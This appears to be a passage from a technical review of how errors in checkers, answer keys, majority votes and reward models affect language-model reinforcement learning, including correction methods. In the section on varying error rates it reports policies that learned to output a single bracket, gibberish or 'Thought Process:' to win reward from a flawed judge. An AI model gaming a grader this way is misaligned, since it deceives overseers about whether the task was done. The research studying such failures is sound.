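The policy also has to be able to find the feature. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the more harmful word, so the checker never made the error, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. When the checker accepted the word only half the time, the original models didn't learn to exploit it either.

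In the tolerance experiment, Egashira and colleagues also tested one-sided ranges, where target errors could push a policy in a predictable direction. A policy whose answers scatter around some value earns the most reward when that value is the centre of the accepted range. If the range extends 10% to either side of the right answer, its centre is correct, but if it runs from the right answer to 10% above, its centre is 5% too high and the policy should learn to overestimate. The one-sided ranges accepted fewer wrong answers than the two-sided range but led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo. The researchers suspect a push towards over- or underestimation, but accuracy alone doesn't show the direction of the errors.

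### A model's own mistakes as reference answers

A wrong answer key has a similar effect to a checker that rewards a feature, except that the rewarded mistake differs from question to question. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied mistakes that the policy was already likely to make. They started from an existing set of maths problems whose recorded answers came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and were meant to be wrong. They removed the roughly 16% of problems whose recorded answers were right, then trained the same model on the remaining 12,769.

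The model trained only on wrong reference answers scored 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than the model trained on correct ones. The loss was 10.0 points on problems from AIME, a harder American competition. Averaged over five tests, the loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. Correcting the rewards for the known error rate did not help, as the section on such corrections covers.

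The policy copied these mistakes easily. Its average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong references than with the right ones, because it already tended to give the recorded answers. A model can always reproduce its own mistakes, whereas many of the reference errors in the robot experiments were impossible to copy.

On a question with a wrong reference, the false-negative rate is 100%. If 40% of the wrong answers repeat the recorded mistake, J is −0.4, and the theory predicts that accuracy on that question will fall to zero. But accuracy on new questions did not collapse, and was about the same as after training with a reward that only checked the answer's format. A plausible reason is that the format carries over to new questions, while many mistakes don't. Still, when Zhu and Kang allowed the model several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than before training.

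References that the policy can hardly ever match can also reduce accuracy. When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers as references, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. GRPO's division by the standard deviation may contribute to this. Most groups get no reward and cause no update, but if one of a group's 16 answers matches the random number, its adjusted reward is +3.9. The few strong updates therefore almost all reinforce wrong answers.

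These results help explain why Plesner and colleagues called their paper *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, while Zhu and Kang call noisy data "destructive". Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to the type of noise. Random flips are unrelated to the content of the answers, so they mostly cancel out over many questions. A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time, and if a model makes similar mistakes on many questions, those mistakes reinforce each other. Zhu and Kang add that most practical checkers follow fixed rules, so random flips are a poor model of their errors.

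The measured losses differ less than the papers' titles suggest. Flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered the MATH-500 score by 3.8 points, and making half of the reference answers wrong lowered it by a little over 3, though this comparison is rough because the models were different. The conclusions differ partly because the standards of success do. Lv and colleagues started from a model that scored 4.8%, and their policy achieved about 95% of the possible gain despite the flips. A developer who wants the best possible model would care more about the lost points.

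### Random rewards that improve a model

If a coin flip decides the reward, right and wrong answers receive the same amount on average, so J is 0 and the theory predicts no systematic change. But *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, and the model's MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards.

Rewarding answers with probabilities other than 50%, from 0.1% to 70%, gave similar improvements at different speeds. However, the Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed the same or got worse. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models, correct rewards clearly outperformed the others, which changed Qwen's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

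The reward contained no information about the answers, so the direction of the change must have come from the model or the training method. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update. The limit typically stops an update from rewarding increases in a word's probability beyond 1.2 times its old value. A word with a probability of 50% can therefore gain 10 percentage points, but a word with a probability of 1% can gain only 0.2. Random rewards would then tend to strengthen whatever the model already does often.

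Qwen2.5-Math often writes code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Training with random and other uninformative rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Shao and colleagues found that, before training, answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. If these accuracies had stayed the same, a rise to 90% would have added about 8 points to overall accuracy, and a rise to 100% would have added 11.5. More frequent code can therefore explain at most about half of the gain.

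Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the effect of clipping. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the rest of the update is random and tends to cancel over time, while a bias accumulates. If the bias were one seventeenth as large as the random part of each update, its total effect would match that of the random part after about 17², or roughly 300, steps. Their stronger evidence is that random rewards often still improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B when they turned clipping off, and that its accuracy sometimes fell with clipping on.

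A second explanation is contamination: the model saw the test problems before this training and memorized them. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, can complete 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Random rewards might then simply make memorized answers more likely. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this on newly generated calculations, with a reward that increased as the model's answer got closer to the correct result. Correct rewards improved the model substantially, while random and incorrect rewards produced at most small and unstable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that training with such rewards activates memorized answers, and traces the effect to particular layers of the network.

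Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation, that models gain from random rewards when they are already strong on the training problems. In one run without clipping, a Llama model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model raised its score from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, although its training later broke down. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B made no comparable gain, and neither did Qwen2.5-Math-7B when it trained on harder problems. But this Llama model doesn't rule out contamination as an explanation, because the models it was built from also showed signs of having been trained on MATH-500.

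The mathematical model only partly supports the third explanation. It calculates how much of the learning signal for right answers is lost when rewards are random. If 12 of 16 answers are right, the expected loss is 12 × 4 ÷ 16 = 3, compared with 8 × 8 ÷ 16 = 4 if 8 are right. This smaller loss may explain why stronger models train more steadily. But a perfect checker would provide a signal of 3 in the first case and 4 in the second, so random rewards remove all of it on average. The mathematical model therefore doesn't explain why accuracy should rise.

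Some of the gain from random rewards may not be real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat careful prompting without training. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, reports that the untrained model's score may have been 64.3% instead of 49.4%, which would reduce the gain to only 6.5 points. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues (2025) in which random rewards did not reliably help and sometimes did harm.

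The cause remains disputed, but the case shows that a policy can change in a consistent direction even when the errors in its reward have none. It also makes other results harder to interpret, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. If Qwen2.5-Math improves on MATH-500 despite a noisy reward, the improvement doesn't show that the reward was informative unless the same model improves less with random rewards.

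## Observed errors in answer keys, majority votes and model-generated targets

In ordinary training, reward errors come from the answer key, the checking program or the model that generates the targets, whereas researchers who corrupt a reward on purpose choose its errors. Most of the real targets that researchers have audited violate at least one of the two assumptions in the simplest calculations: that target noise averages to zero and that it doesn't depend on the policy. Results below without a named source are new calculations, mostly from published figures.

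### Answer checkers and answer keys

Most programs that check maths answers use hand-written rules to decide whether two answers are equal. These rules miss many equivalent answers, such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, collected 8,000 answers to problems from four training sets and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge each one against the reference answer. They then tested three common rule-based checkers on the answers of a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers also rejected 14% of the right answers on average, and up to 22% on the hardest training set.

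The 99% is a share of accepted answers, so it doesn't give the false-positive rate directly. If 80% of all answers were right, the checkers could have accepted at most about 3.5% of the wrong ones, and J would be about 0.83 or higher.

A much larger audit found a similar rate, although its headline figure looks worse because it is a share of rejected answers only. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a reasoning model answer about 250,000 maths problems four times each, and examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two other language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were right, and a manual check of 200 of those 87,000 found one mistake. The checker accepted at most 774,000 of the roughly one million answers, so it wrongly rejected about 10% of the right answers, or somewhat more. The usual causes of wrong rejections were ordinary words in an answer,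 formatting, and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) avoided the need for a judge by rewriting answers in ways guaranteed to preserve their meaning, so that every rejection is an error. Over 307,420 verdicts, four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on about half of the rewrites. These percentages show which forms of answer are wrongly rejected, but not how often a policy writes them. The audit also found systematic false positives in one checker, which, according to Gupta and Joshi, accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more.

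Language models that act as judges tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison on MATH-500 by Cai and colleagues (2025). A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. J is about 0.90 for the checker and 0.50 for the judge. One exception is AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for maths, which in another study accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

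A checker that works perfectly will still misgrade answers if the answer key is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite findings that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, are wrong, and that 62% of a sample of database questions had annotation errors. A wrong entry causes the same error every time it is used. Programming tasks often use tests instead of a key, and these tend to accept some incorrect programs. The original tests for MBPP, another set of programming problems, accept 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejects. But only about half of those programs were found to be wrong on inspection, so the longer tests also reject some correct programs.

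### Error rates that vary with the question and the policy

Checker errors cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the checker's failures on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53. At that correlation, averaging over eight answers reduces noise only about as much as averaging over 1.7 answers with independent errors. The difficulty of the question may account for part of the clustering.

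Wrong rejections also leave GRPO with fewer questions to learn from. Early in the training runs of Xu and colleagues, the checker marked every answer wrong for 50% of the questions, while language models did so for only 35%. Wrongly rejected answers made up about 20% of all answers during training, compared with about 9% in the large audit. The choice of questions may explain some of this difference. The researchers picked questions on which a reasoning model had succeeded once in four attempts. If they used the same checker to count successes, they would have favoured questions whose answers it tends to misjudge.

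Error rates also depend on the policy that writes the answers. Huang and colleagues found that a rule-based checker rejected more correct answers from strong models than from weak ones. They attribute this to strong models solving harder problems, whose answers take more complicated forms. Model judges can instead become too lenient. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that caught 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one. Error rates can therefore change during training even when the checker stays the same.

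The change is largest when training leads a policy to outputs that a judge wrongly accepts. Huang and colleagues trained a small language model to judge answers, which made it more accurate on their test data. They then rewarded a policy using a rule-based checker followed by this judge. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply, while the share of answers that GPT-4o graded as correct fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening bracket, or with long stretches of gibberish. Gupta and Joshi report a similar case, in which 94% of a policy's outputs came to consist of the words "Thought Process:".

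A weakness in a judge doesn't mean that a policy will exploit it. The same small judge accepted lone symbols in 23.6% of adversarial tests before its extra training and 29.5% afterwards, yet the policy trained with the earlier version never exploited this. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to do so. A different judge, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, accepted such symbols in 0.2% of tests, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment throughout training. Errors in program tests can also be stable. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with the original MBPP tests in which wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps.

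### The policy's own majority answer as the target

If there is no answer key, the policy can supply one. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the policy answer each question 64 times, takes the most common answer as the reference, and rewards the answers that match it. The paper trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on the AIME 2024 problems. At the start of training, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were right.

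This happened because the model's wrong answers were scattered. The most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total. When the majority is wrong, the answers that match it earn a reward by mistake, but all other wrong answers correctly earn 0. If p is the share of answers that match a wrong majority and r is the share of right answers, then

share of correct rewards for that problem = 1 − p − r

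The overall error was 8%, and all of it came from the 63% of problems where the majority answer was wrong, so p + r averaged about 13% on those problems.

The 92% reward accuracy is high largely because the model was right only about 13% of the time. A checker that rejected every answer would have given the correct reward in about 87% of cases and taught the policy nothing. On the problems where the majority answer was wrong, right answers always earned 0 and some wrong answers earned 1, so J was negative. The useful signal came from the 37% of problems where the majority was right. Training still raised accuracy on the full set from 12.9% to 40.2%.

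The weakness of the method is that the target error depends on the policy. Suppose, for example, that the outputs are numbers and the reward is the negative squared distance between each output and the policy's average output. The policy can raise this reward only by making its outputs more alike, and nothing moves the average. If the average starts 0.5 too high, it stays 0.5 too high while the reward rises to its maximum.

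*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) proves a similar result for majority votes. Each round of training multiplies the odds of the majority answer by up to e^(1/β), where β is the weight of the KL penalty. If β is 1 and each round optimizes fully, the majority answer's probability rises from 16.6% to 35% after one round and 97% after five. The proof assumes that the majority answer to each question never changes and that the penalty is measured against the latest policy, not the original one. Under these assumptions, the policy becomes certain of the answer it preferred at the start, even if that answer is wrong.

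As this happens, p approaches 1 on every question with a wrong majority, and all the rewards for that question become wrong. The share of correct rewards therefore falls to the share of correct majorities. In the AIME example, it would drop from 92% to 37% even if no majority changed from correct to wrong. The training reward would rise throughout, because it measures only agreement with the majority.

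He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems, once with majority answers as the reward targets and once with the correct answers. At first the two policies did equally well on competition problems. With longer training, the majority-vote reward kept rising while the share of correct rewards and the test scores fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one run the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Tuning the training settings delayed the collapse, but even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps.

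The proof explains only part of this collapse. If the majorities never changed, the share of correct rewards could not fall below the initial share of correct majorities. In several models the share of correct rewards fell below 1%, so some correct majorities must have become wrong. This probably happened because one policy answers all the questions, so training on one question changes the answers to others. Such changes can also improve the majorities. Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model on problems from AMC, another competition. Its average accuracy ended more than 20 points above its initial majority accuracy, so some wrong majorities must have become right.

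Which effect dominates seems to depend on the number of training problems. In 600-step runs by He and colleagues, training on 32 or 128 problems never led to collapse, while training on 512 or more always did. They suggest that a policy can memorize a few answers without changing its general behaviour, and they found that it moved about half as far from its starting point with 32 problems as with 512. When they trained on 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong, the policy still improved on other problems. That gain can't have come from correct targets, but it may have the same disputed causes as the gains from random rewards, since this was also a Qwen model.

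The collapse also depends on the model. The share of correct rewards stayed above 0.8 for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from a stronger reasoning model, but fell almost to zero within 200 steps for a base model of the same size. Average scores can hide the damage for a while. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of majority voting in which three models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and newly learned 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose. A policy that becomes certain of its majority answers would behave this way, because it would gain accuracy on problems it often solved and stop solving those it solved only occasionally.

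### Pictures from a slower teacher

ReDiF (Tighkhorshid et al.) rewards a fast image generator, the student, for matching one random sample from a slower teacher. In one experiment, both start from the same random noise and prompt, and the teacher produces an image in 50 steps while the student takes 5.

The reward compares the two pictures using up to four encoders, networks that discard information by compressing a picture into a shorter list of numbers. A colour picture of 512 × 512 pixels contains 786,432 values. If an encoder reduces it to 1,000 numbers, small changes in at least 785,432 independent directions have no first-order effect on those numbers. Tighkhorshid and colleagues prove the general result and show that, with several encoders, the reward is unaffected by changes that alter none of the encoders' outputs.

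This is useful early in training, because the comparison ignores much of the random texture in the teacher's picture. But once the student matches everything that the encoders register, the reward does not constrain the rest of the picture. Tighkhorshid and colleagues found that the reward can keep rising after the pictures have stopped improving. Most of the rise in reward came in the first ten rounds of training, and by rounds 12 to 17 the students had gained about all they could. The researchers continued one run to 50 rounds, and by round 35 it was producing visible artefacts that the reward did not penalize. The teacher's picture had no such artefacts, so the student wasn't copying an error in the target. The evidence for this decline comes from one prompt and one random seed. With smaller pictures, quality levelled off but did not get worse in the range they measured.

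Because the reward doesn't indicate when to stop training, they chose the number of rounds using a separate score, the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs, and lower is better. They measured it on prompts used for neither training nor the final evaluation, and chose 20 rounds for the larger pictures and 100 for the smaller ones. On the larger pictures, the student reached an FID of 26.4, while the teacher scored 24.6 with its usual 50 steps and 31.5 with only 5. FID has limits too, since it also relies on a network's features.

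A reward that compares pixels directly has no such blind spots. Tighkhorshid and colleagues expect it to go wrong later in training, but the student also learns from it more slowly, reaching an FID of 29.8 with the same amount of training. The experiment does not measure the teacher's recurring mistakes, such as extra fingers, which a better similarity measure would make the student copy more faithfully.

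### Labels for single steps of reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, so training one requires step-by-step labels. Human labels are expensive, so developers often have a language model complete the solution several times from a given step. They label the step as right if any completion reaches the right final answer.

These labels depend on the model that completes the solution. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a wrong step gets a good label if the model later notices and corrects the mistake, and how a right step gets a bad label if the model fails later on.

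With more completions, fewer right steps are labeled bad, but more wrong steps are labeled good. Suppose a model recovers from one wrong step 5% of the time and finishes correctly from one difficult but right step 10% of the time. With 8 completions, the wrong step has a 34% chance of being labeled good, and the right step has a 43% chance of being labeled bad. With 32 completions, these chances become 81% and 3%. A stronger model has the same effect, because it more often recovers from wrong steps and finishes correctly from right ones.

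Xie and colleagues compared such labels with human ones, using seven completing models and 8 completions per step. The labels agreed with the human ones for 61.0% to 66.5% of steps. Larger models did not consistently agree more with the human labels. A general model with 32 billion parameters reached 63.1%, while a maths model with 1.5 billion reached 65.5%. Xie and colleagues then used another language model to look for completions that explicitly corrected the step being labelled, and stopped counting these as successes. For one completing model, agreement rose from 61.0% to 68.2%, which supports their view that self-correction causes many of the errors. The human labels are imperfect too, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in this collection are wrong.

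The reward model's errors are usually determined before the policy trains, but they reflect the abilities of the model that completed the solutions, which may differ from the policy's. Gupta and Joshi report that a frozen process reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes. In another study they cite, 43% of a policy's gain in reward disappeared when researchers reworded its answers, so the policy had partly learned a style that the reward model scored higher.

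### From observed errors to their effects

An audit can establish the direction of the errors, whether they cluster, and whether they change with the policy, but it can't show what the policy would have learned without them. For example, checkers often misjudge answers to hard questions, which policies also learn slowly for other reasons. Slow learning on badly checked questions therefore doesn't prove that the checking errors caused it.

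To measure the effect of target errors, researchers have to change only the target. He and colleagues did this by training on majority answers and correct answers in parallel, and their comparison is good evidence that the majority targets caused the later collapse. Two comparisons in the survey by Gupta and Joshi show that error rates predict effects poorly. When Xu and colleagues used a small language model to restore wrongly rejected answers, the policy's final score rose from 51.8 to 54.5. By contrast, the incomplete MBPP tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2.

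The data from an ordinary training run can't replace such comparisons. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that these data are in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers or to identify which ones they are. For example, if a checker accepts 80% of a policy's answers, the rewards look the same whether all of the accepted answers are right or only 70% of the policy's answers are right and another 10% are wrong but accepted. Collecting more of the same rewards would not distinguish the two cases.

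Moya and colleagues therefore add audits, in which a more reliable source checks whether some answers are correct. In their experiments, which included a language model, a correction based on partial audits reduced wrongly accepted answers and increased correct ones. A small audit can reveal a common error. If 1% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong answer. But the sample has to come from the current policy. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, the judge had received few answers consisting of a single bracket before training, so an audit then would probably have missed the error that later became dominant.

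## Tests of corrections that use a known noise distribution

A designer who has measured the errors in a reward can try to cancel them in advance by changing the reward so that its average over the errors equals the reward an error-free target would give. This requires knowing the distribution of the target noise for a distance reward, or the two error rates for a right-or-wrong reward. Results without a named source are again new calculations.

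### Distance rewards

Rewards based on squared distance need little correction. If the noise averages 0.5, the designer subtracts 0.5 from every observed target. If the noise variance depends on what the policy does, the designer adds the variance back to the reward. In the earlier example of two ways to do a task, this changes the expected reward from −0.24 to −0.20 for the quiet way and from −0.25 to 0 for the noisy way, so the policy learns the noisy way, which is better. The designer has to know the variance for each way separately, because adding the same overall variance to both rewards would not change their ranking.

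For the exponential reward, bell-shaped noise of variance v widens the average reward and lowers its peak. The designer can compensate by starting with a reward that is narrower and taller than the intended one:

corrected reward = s ÷ √(s² − v) × exp(−(y − T)² ÷ 2(s² − v))

Averaging over the noise adds v to the corrected reward's squared width, which brings it back to s², and lowers the height to 1, so the average is exactly the intended reward. This correction is deconvolution applied to a reward. For example, if s = 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, v is 0.36, so the corrected reward has a width of √0.64 = 0.8 and a height of 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

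The uncorrected reward already peaks at t, so the correction matters only when the policy has to trade accuracy for something else. With the effort penalty of 0.1y² from the earlier example, noise of this size moves the best output from 0.83t to 0.76t when t is small, and the correction moves it back to 0.83t.

The correction makes the reward vary more. For a policy that outputs exactly t, the standard deviation of the reward rises from 0.16 to 0.27. If v were 0.9, it would be 1.1, more than the average reward of 1. At v = s², the corrected reward would be an infinitely tall and narrow spike. When v is larger than s², the division in deconvolution gives finer waves larger weights, without limit, and no reward function corresponds to the result. If the noise is as wide as the intended reward, the designer has to choose a wider reward. With v = 1, for example, an intended width of 1.5 is still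 achievable.

The correction helps even when the noise estimate is rough. If the designer assumes a noise variance of a and the true variance is v, the average reward has a squared width of s² + v − a. Its peak stays at t, but the pull towards t near the peak is (s² ÷ (s² + v − a))^(3/2) times the intended pull. In the example, where the true standard deviation is 0.6, assuming 0.5 makes the pull 14% too weak and assuming 0.7 makes it 23% too strong. Without any correction, it is 37% too weak.

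When the noise is lopsided, the correction can remove a real bias. The centred exponential noise used earlier left the policy 0.30 too low when s was 1. Write f(d) for the intended reward at distance d from the true target, and f′(d) for its slope. The corrected reward is then

f(y − T − 1) + f′(y − T − 1)

and integrating by parts shows that its average over the noise is f(y − t). It gives the most reward to outputs 0.38 above the observed target, because most of the targets are too low. This correction exists for any width s, since the Fourier transform of exponential noise falls much more slowly than that of bell-shaped noise.

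Both formulas assume that the noise is redrawn each time a target is used. If the program stores one target with bell-shaped noise and reuses it, the corrected reward still peaks at T, and the policy learns the error as before. GRPO causes a further problem when a group shares one target, because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. That standard deviation depends on where the target fell, so the division changes the weights in the average that the correction relies on. Without the division, the correction holds exactly. No published experiment appears to train a policy on a deconvolved distance reward.

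### Right-or-wrong rewards

The equivalent correction for an answer checker is

corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) ÷ J

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.3, J is 0.6. An accepted answer then gets a reward of (1 − 0.1) ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, and a rejected one gets −0.1 ÷ 0.6 = −0.17. The checker accepts 70% of right answers, so their average reward is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so their average reward is 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.17 = 0. These averages are the rewards a perfect checker would give.

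The variance of the corrected reward for a right answer is the false-negative rate times one minus that rate, divided by J². Here that gives a standard deviation of 0.76. With a false-positive rate of 0.4 and a false-negative rate of 0.5, J is only 0.1 and the corrected rewards are 6 and −4. The standard deviation rises to 5, although the average gap between right and wrong answers is still 1.

The formula comes from Natarajan and colleagues (2013), who showed how to train on mislabelled data when the two error rates are known, by turning any loss function into an unbiased estimate of the loss on clean labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2018) brought the idea to reinforcement learning and allows any finite number of reward levels. Its method inverts a matrix of the probabilities that each true reward turns into each observed one. With two levels, the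 inverse gives the formula above, and J is the determinant of the matrix.

### Why GRPO cancels the correction

The corrected reward is the observed reward times a constant, minus another constant. GRPO removes both constants when it subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, so the normalized rewards are the same whether they are computed from the observed rewards of 1 and 0 or the corrected rewards of 1.5 and −0.17.

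A correction therefore has to come after the division or replace the divisor. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) replaces the divisor with an estimate of the standard deviation that the *true* rewards would have. The estimate comes from the variance of the corrected rewards within the group, minus the part that the checking errors contribute. If a policy is right half the time and the error rates are again 0.1 and 0.3, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.67, of which 0.42 comes from the errors. The remaining 0.25 is the variance of the true rewards.

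The estimate is unbiased but imprecise in small groups. With the rates above, if the checker accepts four answers in a group of five, the group size El Mansouri and colleagues used, the estimated variance is −0.08. El Mansouri and colleagues replace values that are too low with a small positive number, and the size of that number then determines how strongly the group affects the policy.

They also corrected Dr. GRPO, a variant that keeps the group mean but drops the division. Without the division, the correction still changes the update, but by less than the formula suggests. When all questions share one pair of error rates, the corrected update is the uncorrected one divided by J. AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, scales each gradient by a running average of its recent size, which cancels most of a constant factor. The remaining effect is to give the reward more weight relative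 to the KL penalty. At J = 0.3, the correction is nearly equivalent to lowering the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.003. A run with the lower coefficient and no correction would show whether the correction adds anything else, but the published comparisons don't include one.

### Results of Noise-corrected GRPO

El Mansouri and colleagues first flipped correct verdicts at random, so they knew the exact error rates. They trained two small language models with Dr. GRPO on GSM8K, a set of about 7,500 school-level word problems, for ten passes over the data. The table gives accuracy in percent on 1,319 test problems, measured with the clean checker.

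| False positives, false negatives | J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 15% | 0.8 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 60.1 | 70.6 |
| 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 20%, 30% | 0.5 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

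Without noise, Qwen reached 74.3% and Llama 65.7%. The correction helped in every row, and for Qwen it recovered between a fifth and a little over half of the accuracy lost to noise. The correction also improved three larger models trained on harder maths problems each time, by 0.5 to 6.7 points.

The Llama results are harder to explain. In three rows, the corrected model did better than the one trained without noise. The theory does not explain this improvement, because the corrected reward has the same average as the clean reward and more variance. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a form of regularization. The improvement could also be due to chance, since they report one run per setting, with a fixed random seed.

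Their three tests with ordinary GRPO, all of which trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, give an idea of how large chance differences can be. One used random flips, with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, and the other two used rewards from existing reward models.

| Source of rewards | Uncorrected | Corrected, usual divisor | Corrected, new divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 75.7 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
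| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.5 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.4 | 73.1 | 75.2 |

With the usual divisor, GRPO cancels the correction, so the first two columns of results come from mathematically the same procedure. They still differ by up to 3.7 points, a drop from 76.5 to 72.8. El Mansouri and colleagues' own proof implies no difference, so variation between runs is a more likely cause of the drop than their explanation, that the correction needs the new divisor. The new divisor's gains over no correction, 2.2 to 2.8 points, are smaller than that variation, although it scored higher in all three comparisons.

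With Dr. GRPO and the same two reward models, the correction raised Qwen's accuracy by 2.3 points with both models, and Llama's by 4.5 points with one and 6.7 with the other. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, Qwen's accuracy rose from 9.0% to 10.5% and Llama's from 8.6% to 8.7%.

These runs had no limit on the size of each update. In a short follow-up test with the limit restored to its usual setting, the correction still raised Llama's accuracy by 4.0 to 7.7 points. With a very tight limit, the benefit almost disappeared, and under the heaviest noise the corrected model did slightly worse than the uncorrected one.

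### Estimating the error rates

Researchers know the error rates when they flip verdicts themselves, but they have to estimate them for a real reward model. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside 20% of the training problems and spoiled half of the correct solutions by changing numbers or inserting bugs. They estimated the false-positive rate as the share of spoiled solutions that the reward model accepted, and the false-negative rate as the share of intact solutions that it rejected.

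They also derive a formula for how many labelled answers are enough to estimate J to a given accuracy. To estimate J to within 10% with 95% confidence, it gives about 2,400 right and 2,400 wrong answers when J is 0.6, and about 88,000 of each when J is 0.1. They used 747 of each, which guaranteed J only to within about 18% for one reward model and 24% for the other.

An error of that size is not serious, because it changes the strength of the update but not its direction. Suppose the designer assumes that the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 30% of right ones, but it actually accepts 20% of wrong answers. After the correction, right answers still average 1, but wrong ones average 0.17 instead of 0, so the gap is 17% smaller than intended.

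A more serious concern is that spoiled solutions may not resemble the mistakes that a policy makes. A changed digit may be easier to detect than a plausible but mistaken argument, and the real false-positive rate would then be higher than the estimate. The rate also varies widely between checkers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that public tests for programs rejected 82% to 91% of wrong answers, a checker for logic puzzles rejected 35% to 56%, and a language model checking answers to olympiad problems rejected only 9% to 13%. For the language model, J can't exceed 0.13, so the correction would multiply every reward, and the noise in it, by at least 7.7. The paper instead treats rejections as reliable and acceptances as undecided.

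### The forward correction

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) call the formula above the backward correction. They also propose a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. It reweights each answer's contribution to the update so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect checker.

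The false-negative rate alone can be enough for a correction. Suppose accepted answers get a weight equal to that rate, and rejected answers get the rate minus 1. With a false-negative rate of 0.3, these weights are 0.3 and −0.7, so right answers average 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0. If the false-positive rate is 0.1, wrong answers average 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6, which is −J. The false-positive rate affects how strongly training discourages wrong answers, but it doesn't change the average for right answers.

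These weights are the ordinary rewards of 1 and 0 minus 0.7, and subtracting a constant leaves the average update unchanged. More generally, if errors depend only on whether an answer is right, the uncorrected update already points in the correct direction. Any benefit of the forward correction under such errors must come from steadier updates or from how the weights combine with GRPO's adjusted rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues apply both corrections after dividing by the standard deviation.

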